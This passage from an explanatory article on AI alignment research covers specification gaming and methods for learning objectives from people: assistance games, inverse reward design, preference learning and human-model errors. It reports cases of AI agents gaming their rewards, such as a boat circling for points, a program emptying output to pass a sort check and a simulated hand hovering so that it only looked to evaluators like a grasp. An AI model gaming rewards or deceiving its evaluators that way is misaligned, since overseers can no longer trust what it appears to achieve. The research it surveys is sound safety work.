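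Krakovna and colleagues explain the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. A bonus for finishing would fix this only if it were large enough for the game's time limit. Suppose the course takes two minutes and has 40 targets worth 10 points each, and a lap of the lagoon takes eight seconds and earns 30 points. In two minutes, racing earns 400 points and circling earns 450. A 100-point bonus for finishing raises the total for racing to 500, but if the game continues for four minutes, circling earns 900. Alternatively, the designer could award points for each target only once.

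OpenAI suggested more general remedies. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. People could also rate its behaviour, and a small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, the agent could train on many similar games to learn what they usually reward. Clark and Amodei noted a danger in this last approach, because an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant in a more dangerous setting.

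The boat behaved much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle 18 years earlier. Steering from the game's display and timing its laps took more skill, but the flaw in the reward was just as simple. The two cases differed more in how they were presented. Randløv and Alstrøm reported the circling as a fault in their first experiments, while OpenAI published the boat's behaviour as a warning that designers often have to use measurable proxies for things they can't measure, and linked it to a research programme.

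Other researchers soon treated the behaviour as a standard problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, each with an agent on a simple grid, cites the boat under the heading "reward gaming". Two existing learning algorithms, both much weaker optimisers than AlphaGo, became good at maximising the reward they received but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The paper calls these failures expected, because neither algorithm could detect the difference.

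### The collections of 2018

In early 2018, several people gathered such cases. In February, Irpan included some in the blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. In March, Lehman and many colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a fact-checked collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In April, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind combined these and other lists into *Specification Gaming Examples*, which began with about 30 cases and grew as readers sent in more.

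More than 20 of the cases in a later copy of Krakovna's list date from before 2016, including Sims's falling creatures, the bicycle and the vibrating soccer player. According to the credits, Sims's creatures reached the list through Lehman and colleagues, the bicycle through a list by the writer Gwern Branwen, and the flipped Lego block through Irpan.

Researchers had therefore been seeing this behaviour for decades without a shared place to report it. Lehman and colleagues write that such stories "rarely fit into the standard scientific narrative" and tended to circulate only among practitioners. They knew of no earlier published collection.

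If a bicycle rides in circles, the sensible response is to correct its reward. But the same list includes a program from 2013 that was supposed to repair faulty software. It made a sorting program output nothing, because an empty list counts as sorted. The list also includes Eurisko, a system that won a naval war game in the early 1980s with a huge number of ships that could neither move nor defend themselves. The methods and tasks have almost nothing in common, so someone who reads these cases together is more likely to blame the practice of writing objectives than any one designer's carelessness.

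The collections can't show that specification gaming had become more common. They include no count of the experiments in which the objective worked, and after 2018 people had a new reason to notice and submit cases. Eurisko is also a doubtful example, since its fleet won under the rules, and whether it cheated depends on what the organisers wanted from the game.

Not everyone who collected the cases drew Dragan's lesson from them. Irpan's title presents reinforcement learning as a method that still often fails, and an agent that exploits its reward is one more reason not to rely on the method. For Dragan, the danger was that optimisation would work. Both views fit the circling boat, which scored very well but was useless at racing.

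Researchers in simulated evolution adopted the new vocabulary within about a year. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to evolved programs and robots, and explains why some of the problems had received so little attention. In many experiments, harmful side effects are impossible by definition because the researchers have designed the robot's surroundings so that it can't damage itself or anything important. That protection disappears when an evolved robot has to work in a complex environment among people.

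## Treating the written reward as evidence of intent, from 2016

In 2016, a group at Berkeley that included Dragan and Stuart Russell proposed a different problem for the robot to solve. Only the person knows the intended reward, and the robot has to earn as much of it as possible without observing it. Anything the person does or writes, including a reward function, is then evidence about the intended reward.

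### A game with one informed player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from two faults in classical inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may infer a reward for having coffee and adopt it as its own, which nobody wants. The method also assumes that the person works efficiently, as if no robot were there. But someone who wants a robot to make the coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first cup is undrinkable.

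They therefore define a game with two players, a human and a robot. The game consists of

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for the probability of each next state after the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which is the same for both players
- a distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and parameters, which both players know
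- a discount factor γ

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot both act, and each sees what the other does. The robot has to choose its actions based only on the history of states and actions.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for teaching or learning. Researchers now usually call this kind of problem an assistance game. The same group used a small version, the off-switch game, to show that a robot uncertain about a person's reward can have a reason to let the person switch it off.

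The paper appeared in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it probably owes little to the match. It opens with Wiener's warning from 1960 and cites Bostrom but not AlphaGo. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019) that the work began when his adviser came back from a sabbatical and suggested a complete change of direction. He told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that some of the motivation could not have passed peer review in 2015, which suggests that the group was already thinking about the problem that year.

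### Why an expert should sometimes teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about making office supplies to show that expert behaviour can be the wrong thing to demonstrate. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

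Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot, which expects expert behaviour, concludes only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Reward from the human's items | Robot makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
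|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the robot's better guess. In general, making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so one of each is better whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Expert behaviour is therefore not the human's best choice, even with a robot that expects an expert.

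The paper's experiment uses a navigation task on a grid. A demonstrator first steers the robot while it watches, and then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward of each square is a weighted sum of features, and the robot infers the weights with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method. One simulated demonstrator collects as much reward as possible. The other chooses the path τ with the largest value of

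φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will sacrifice to teach. On a map with two good areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. The teacher visits both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the demonstrators on 500 random rewards, with 3 features and with 10. After watching the teacher, the robot inferred the reward more accurately and lost less reward when it acted alone. In a second experiment, the teacher did best with a robot that modelled the demonstrator as fairly good. A robot learns nothing from a path if it models the demonstrator as random, and it also learns less if it models the demonstrator as perfect, because many different rewards have the same best path.

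No people took part, and the teaching program had an exact model of how the robot would interpret its demonstrations. The experiment shows that teaching can help, but not that people would find the right demonstrations.

### The designer's reward as a clue

Most designers tune a written reward by trial and error, as Crusher's engineers did, rather than demonstrate the task to the robot. Hadfield-Menell said in 2019 that AI researchers had tended not to count this process as part of AI. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) brought part of it into the theory. The paper's opening sentence fits Dragan's account of why objectives began to matter: "Robots are becoming more capable of optimizing their reward functions."

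They assume a designer tends to choose a proxy reward that, in the training environment, leads to behaviour that is good according to the intended reward. Dragan, a co-author, described her own tuning in much the same way. The assumption doesn't cover situations the designer never considered, so the proxy is poor evidence about those.

Let w be the weights of the intended reward and w̃ the weights of the proxy. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that pursues w̃ in training. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is

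P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The product w·φ̃ is the intended reward that the robot earns in training. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies the designer could have written, and β measures the designer's skill. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The paper's running example is a robot that encounters lava after training on maps without any. Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over 6 squares of dirt and a shortcut over 2 squares of dirt and 2 of grass. The designer sets the reward to −1 per square of dirt and −3 per square of grass. Lava isn't on the map, so it gets 0. The robot takes the dirt route, which scores −6, while the shortcut scores −8.

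The robot starts with six possible intended rewards, all equally likely. Dirt is −1 in all of them, grass is −3 or −1, and lava is −20, 0 or +20. The designer could have written any of the six. Three of them would have sent the robot along the dirt route and three along the shortcut. To keep the sums short, this example sets β to 1 and assumes the robot always takes its best route.

If grass is really −3, the probability that the designer writes this proxy is e⁻⁶ / (3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁸), or about 0.294. If grass is really −1, the shortcut is worth −4, so the probability is e⁻⁶ / (3e⁻⁶ + 3e⁻⁴), or about 0.040. The lava value doesn't appear in either formula. The robot's new probabilities are:

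| Intended reward for grass | Lava −20 | Lava 0 | Lava +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| −1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The robot now assigns an 88% probability that grass carries a penalty, up from 50%. Its estimate for lava has not changed, even though the designer included a number for lava in the reward function.

### Cautious planning

Suppose the new map offers a route over 3 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, or a detour over 8 squares of dirt. A robot that takes the proxy literally scores the routes at −3 and −8 and drives through the lava. A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava but maximises expected reward also drives through it, because the three possible lava values average to 0.

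Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. With lava at −20, the short route scores −23, so the robot takes the detour. But if lava were really worth +20, the short route would have scored 17, which is 25 points more than the detour. They acknowledge that such a robot avoids unfamiliar good things, like a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

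Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point for comparing the candidate rewards. Suppose one candidate gives the left route 10 and the right route 8, and another gives them 2 and 3. The worst case is 2 for the left route and 3 for the right, so the robot goes right. Adding 100 to both routes under the second candidate doesn't change which route that candidate favours, but the worst case becomes 10 for the left route and 8 for the right, so the robot goes left. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely for this reason.

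The remedy is for the designer to choose something that every candidate reward function must score equally. This choice determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If the designer chooses the starting position, the robot tends to stay there. If the designer chooses the average behaviour from training, the robot tries to do something similar, which worked best in the paper's preliminary tests.

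### Tests in Lavaland

The experiments took place in a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but the designer had not thought about it. A second version tested reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test, the first read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A literal robot that relies on the second sensor heads for the lava. Inverse reward design gives equal probability to a reward that relies on the first sensor, so a cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors identify. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal robot.

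The harder versions had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava, because rewards that would penalise lava's unfamiliar numbers fitted the training behaviour as well as the designer's reward did. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as a target, which left the robot with much less evidence that the terrain was unfamiliar.

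The designer in these tests was also simulated. In the two simpler versions the program picked the proxy at random, so the results are weak evidence about the mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model treats errors as independent, whereas a real designer may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The robot also needs a lot of information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the robot knows which proxies the designer could have chosen and how it would behave under each one. Crusher's engineers might have struggled to supply that information.

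### The prior that both players know

Mathematical analyses of these games usually assume that both players know how likely each reward is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which recasts the assistance game as one player sending messages to another, still assumes that all the game's parameters are common knowledge. In practice, no one gives the robot a correct list of what people might want.

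Hadfield-Menell replied on AXRP that the right prior depends on what it is used for. A company with many customers could fit a prior to data about them, while someone looking for dangers should include as wide a range of rewards as possible. He is more worried about missing features. Evidence can correct a probability that starts out too low, but not one that starts at zero. If the robot in the lava example had considered only 0 and +20 as possible rewards for lava, its worst case for the short route would have been −3, and the cautious robot would have driven into the lava.

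This is a serious limit because hand-written rewards also usually go wrong when a feature is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli studied a repeated game in which a person gives the robot orders. When they hid enough of the relevant features, the robot could become confidently wrong and disobey in the first round.

### People who don't play the best strategy

The best pair of strategies may require the two players to agree on a code in advance. In a maze where the human's moves carry no penalty, for example, the human could use left and right turns as binary digits to spell out the whole reward. But if the robot misread the code, it might do the opposite of what the human wants. If the robot imitated the human's route instead, it would learn less about the reward, though its mistakes would be less severe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said in 2016 that programming both players with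 a coordinated strategy is "clearly infeasible in reality".

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue that a robot should nevertheless expect some teaching. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person moves first.

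Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially assigns A a 20% probability. The person puts a block at the side. An expert who wanted B would do the same half the time, so a robot that assumes the person is an expert raises its probability for A only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. It puts its block on top and completes B. The robot would also have completed B if the person had started on top, so the person has no way to get A.

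If a robot expects the person to be teaching it, it interprets a block placed at the side as a request for shape A, because someone who wanted shape B would have started on top to leave no doubt. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot's initial beliefs.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this responsiveness is valuable even if the person isn't really teaching. In their own example, though, it can lead to more mistakes. If 80% of people want B and don't think about the robot, half of them start at the side and get A. The responsive robot is then wrong 40% of the time, while the robot that expects an expert is wrong only for the 20% who want A. But people can correct the responsive robot by learning to start on top, and they can't correct the other one at all.

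Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions about the human. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a robot that has to learn the shared reward while working with a partner who may not act optimally, and finds that the robot can learn efficiently when its own choices strongly affect what happens next. People may also not know their own θ. Someone who has never tried tea or coffee has to taste both to find out which they prefer, and Hadfield-Menell worked on a version of the game in which the person learns their preferences like this. He has also said that fixed preferences are a simplification he adopted to make progress.

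When a robot helps several people, they no longer all share one reward. In Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues' *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), each person demonstrates what they like, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. A person can gain by exaggerating their preferences, but having to make a choice they don't really want discourages this.

### The cost of finding a solution

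Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state. The robot doesn't need to remember the whole history, only the current state and its probabilities for each θ. But at each step, the planner still has to consider rules that specify the human's action for every θ. With 5 possible actions and 20 values of θ, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, such rules.

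Some games are much easier to solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve theirs exactly, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. Their method works only if the person can signal any goal in one move without penalty, which is true of the blocks but not of the office supplies.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers repeated games without that restriction. In each round the human sees a new θ and acts, and then the assistant responds. The two start without a common language and learn separately. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science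 is false. This limit applies to the hardest games, and a particular game may allow much better results.

### An assistant for building houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, 2025) is the most ambitious practical attempt. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

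Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly. The researchers warn that this change could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so it can place the blocks itself.

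AssistanceZero instead extends AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero's search requires the reward and the next state, but here the reward depends on a hidden plan and the next state depends on the person's next action. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict that action and to estimate the probability that the plan has each type of block at each position in the grid. The search uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of actions and averages the reward over the possible plans. If the network gives an 80% chance that a position should be wood, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

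They tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with extra tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well when it acted without searching, so the search mattered mainly in training.

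The objection about sensible humans also applies to the simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people, predicted people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly. The best compromise used imitation to guide a search. After 10 minutes it had completed 75% of a house on its own, compared with 80% for real people and 41% for the corresponding imitation model.

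With this better model, the simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero's help. With an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, the person still needed 241. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the imitator learned from only a few sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections, such as when it had built a wall too high and, after the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

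These results answer much of the objection about computation and part of the one about human behaviour, since the assistant helped real people after training with a simulated person. The assistant maximises average reward, without the worst-case caution of inverse reward design. That is reasonable in Minecraft, where a wrong block loses one point and anyone can remove it, but it would be a poor approach to hazards such as lava.

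The hidden goal was also exact. During training, the software compared every block with a finished plan, so the intended reward was fully written down but hidden from the assistant. Nobody has such a plan for a tidy room or a comfortable drive, so an engineer training an assistant for those would still need a way to score the result.

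## Learning objectives from human feedback and its errors, from 2015

People who can't write a score for a comfortable drive can usually tell which of two drives was more comfortable. According to Dragan, her group began learning rewards from such comparisons in 2015 and 2016, in work by Dorsa Sadigh. The idea was older, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites research on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011. Roboticists soon used other evidence of what people want, including pushes on a robot's arm and the state of a room before the robot enters it. All these methods need a model of the human, and their results depend on how good that model is.

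### Noisy-rational choice

The usual human model assumes that people tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. If a person compares two behaviours A and B with total rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

Roboticists call such a person noisily rational. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 every choice is random, and at a very large β the person almost never picks the worse option. The formula is the two-option case of the one Ziebart and colleagues applied to drivers' routes.

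Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup of coffee over a laptop in 4 seconds or around it in 7. The owner loses 1 point per second, and w points if the coffee passes over the laptop. The robot considers w = 1 and w = 5 equally likely, and β is 1. If w is 1, the short path is worth −5 and the detour −7, so the owner picks the detour with probability e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁵), or 12%. If w is 5, the short path is worth −9, and the probability that the owner picks the detour rises to 88%.

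The owner picks the detour, so the robot gives w = 5 a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%. This rises to 98% if the owner picks the detour again and falls back to 50% if the owner picks the short path. A robot that assumed a β of 0.5 would have reached only 73% after the first answer, so a robot that overestimates how carefully the owner chooses changes its estimate too much after each answer.

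The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference between options is large. If one option is 10 points better and β is 1, the person would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. People press the wrong button more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

### Choosing which question to ask

A person will answer only so many questions. In 2017 Sadigh, Dragan and two colleagues published a method in which the robot chooses the pairs to show, so that each answer reduces its uncertainty about the reward. In the coffee example, the robot could vary the length of the detour:

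| Extra time for the detour | Owner picks it if w = 1 | Owner picks it if w = 5 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50% | 98% | 0.26 bits |
| 3 seconds | 12% | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 10 seconds | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.003 bits |

One bit of information would be enough to determine which of the two values of w is correct. Asking about the 10-second detour provides almost no information because the owner would refuse it under either value.

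*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) applied comparisons to driving, using seven features such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Its 7,000 prepared questions came from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic scenes. Every drive was the best under some reward function, so comparing two drives in effect meant comparing two reward functions. Using only such drives also kept the questions sensible. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) points out that a robot that chooses questions only to gain the most information may show unrealistic drives, but people need realistic ones to express what they want.

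### A push as evidence

Robots used to treat a
 person's push on their arm as a disturbance. The safer ones gave way, then returned to their original path once the person let go. Dragan, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and Marcia O'Malley first published a different response in 2017. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing the task wrongly, so a push is evidence about the objective.

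In a simple version, the robot compares its planned path with the path after the push and adjusts each weight in proportion to the change in its feature. Suppose the arm planned to carry a cup 40 cm above the table, and the person pushes it down to 20 cm. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight on height changes by 0.01 × (20 − 40) = −0.2, which favors lower paths for the rest of the task.

The same push may also have moved the arm from 30 cm to 25 cm away from a laptop. The weight on distance from the laptop then changes by −0.05, and the arm tends to move slightly closer to the laptop, which the person did not intend. One remedy is to let each push change only one weight. Losey and colleagues reduced this unintended learning, which made learning more efficient, and found that robots that learned from pushes performed their tasks better and satisfied people more.

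The timing of a person's intervention is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from 120 people into comparisons. They treated the corrected path as better than the one it replaced, though not necessarily the best possible. They also compared moments before the correction, on the theory that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse. Path comparisons were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and comparisons of the earlier moments were good for forecasting corrections. Combining the two did well at both, even for people not included in the training data.

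### What an undisturbed room reveals

A robot can also learn from people who aren't there. In Dragan's example, a robot is told to clean up a room with a house of cards in it. The robot can infer, without further instruction, that it should leave the cards standing. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains that someone must have built the house of cards, and nobody would put in so much effort without caring about the result.

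Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Dragan was a co-author. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot considers many possible rewards for Alice. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the room as it now stands:

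P(room | θ) = Σ P(past, room | θ)

It then chooses the reward θ that makes the current state of the room most likely. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 10 times, and a person who didn't care about the vase would walk into it on half of all crossings. If Alice didn't care, the chance that the vase would still be intact is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If she does care, it would certainly be intact. The intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares.

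Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives. The first is a robot that follows its stated reward literally. The other two are general precautions, one penalising any change to the room's features and the other penalising actions that make some states unreachable, such as any state with an intact vase.

| Test | Literal reward | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
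|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no stated reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, not mentioned in the reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot penalized for change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple test, the robot that used inference saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, then harvested more.

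The last test shows the method's main weakness. If Alice had no reason to go near a vase, it would have survived whether or not she cared, so the robot learned nothing about it and walked through it. A robot that doesn't know where Alice started can do better, because it also considers pasts in which she might have broken the vase. The method also needs hand-written features and an exact model of how the room changes, and it can mistake neglect for preference, as when people leave a sink full of dirty dishes. The inferred reward usually makes the present state look ideal, which encourages the robot to do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred reward to a stated one and tuned the balance between them.

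*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all these kinds of evidence as noisy-rational choices from different sets of options. A comparison is a choice between two clips, and the state of a room is a choice among all the states it could have been in. For example, if people could have walked across a carpet but it is still pristine, the paper treats this as a choice to keep off it.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

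These methods mostly used a short list of features that an engineer had written. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the list with a neural network. Their paper supports Dragan's view of why objectives became a concern. They note that reinforcement learning had recently succeeded mainly where the reward was well specified, citing AlphaGo and the Atari agents. They then ask how anyone would write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

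The training has three parts, which run at the same time:

- An agent acts in a simulator and learns to maximise the reward that a reward model predicts.
- A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or skips the pair.
- The reward model adjusts its predictions until the noisy-rational formula fits the person's answers as well as possible.

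The researchers used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot, called Hopper, to do backflips. A member of the team answered about 900 questions in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. This reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and some other measurements. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot trained on it also flipped, but much less elegantly.

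They also tried the method on eight standard simulated robotics tasks, where they could check the result against a known reward. With 700 human answers per task, agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. On one task, a four-legged robot did better with human answers than with answers computed from the real reward, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Atari games needed 5,500 answers and gave mixed results. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

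The choice of questions helped less than the theory suggests. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. The timing of the questions mattered more. In one test, a program used the real reward to answer all the questions at the start of training, so the reward model never learned from clips of a skilled agent. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it kept the rally going indefinitely. New comparisons during training can correct such errors, because a person who sees the endless rally will prefer something else.

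### The hand that only seemed to grasp

New comparisons don't help if the person can't see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, with people judging video clips of its attempts. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

The trick works because a flat picture doesn't record distance. A hand 10 cm wide and 50 cm from the camera fills as much of the picture as a hand 20 cm wide and 1 m away. Some early clips probably showed the hand to one side of the object, and others happened to show it in front. Evaluators would have preferred the latter because they looked more like a grasp. The reward model would then have learned to score that position highly, and the agent would have learned to return to it. The agent didn't need any notion of an evaluator to learn this, although Krakovna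 and colleagues say that it "learned to fool the human evaluator".

If people could not distinguish hovering from grasping, they would choose each about half the time, and a reward model fitted to their answers would give both the same reward. The agent would probably find hovering first, because it requires only that the hand be in the right line of sight, while a real grasp requires the fingers to close around the object at the right place. The agent would then have no reason to go on to grasping. Better optimisation would not fix this, because a real grasp would not score any higher.

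OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. As with Sims's falling creatures, someone noticed the exploit and found a specific repair, but learning the reward had moved the fault from the designer's formula to the evaluator's judgement. Anyone who read the reward for the flipped Lego block could have seen that it rewarded the height of the bottom face. Nobody could read the hand's reward that way, because it was a neural network trained on many human judgements, each of them reasonable given what the evaluator could see.

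OpenAI accepted this limit, writing that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of which behaviours look correct. The case also complicates the claim that stronger optimisation exposes bad objectives, because hovering and the exploit of Vamplew's line-following robot both probably took little optimisation.

### Small errors in the human model

In the hovering example, the robot's model of human behavior wrongly assumed that people choose according to what happened, when they chose according to what the camera showed. People depart from the noisy-rational model in many other ways, such as overvaluing immediate rewards or underestimating inertia. In her 2023 talk, Dragan called the model "completely wrong" but still useful. Since no human model will ever be perfect, it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

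Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in a robot's model of human behavior affect the rewards it infers from demonstrations. The robot picks the reward parameters θ̃ that make a person's actions most likely under its human model. With a correct model, it would pick the true parameters θ*. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts choices that follow another, which is zero for a perfect match. If a person turns left 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is about 0.037.

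Their first theorem applies when actions can take any value in a continuous range. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, yet causes a squared error in the reward parameters that is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The reward favours numbers near 0 when θ is near 0, and numbers near 1 when θ is near 1. The person behaves exactly as the robot expects, except when θ is below 0.001. The person is then a billion times more likely than expected to choose a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person still chooses a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the robot's model of the person is almost right. But if the robot's only demonstration is the number 1, it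 infers that θ is about 1, while a robot with the correct model would infer that θ is about 0.

Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to fall exactly on the actions the robot happened to observe. Their second theorem excludes it with a condition called strong log-concavity. For each action, a graph of the logarithm of its probability against θ must curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. The graph therefore has at most one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as θ increases, it can't become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla.

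Under this condition, the average squared error in the reward obeys

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence)

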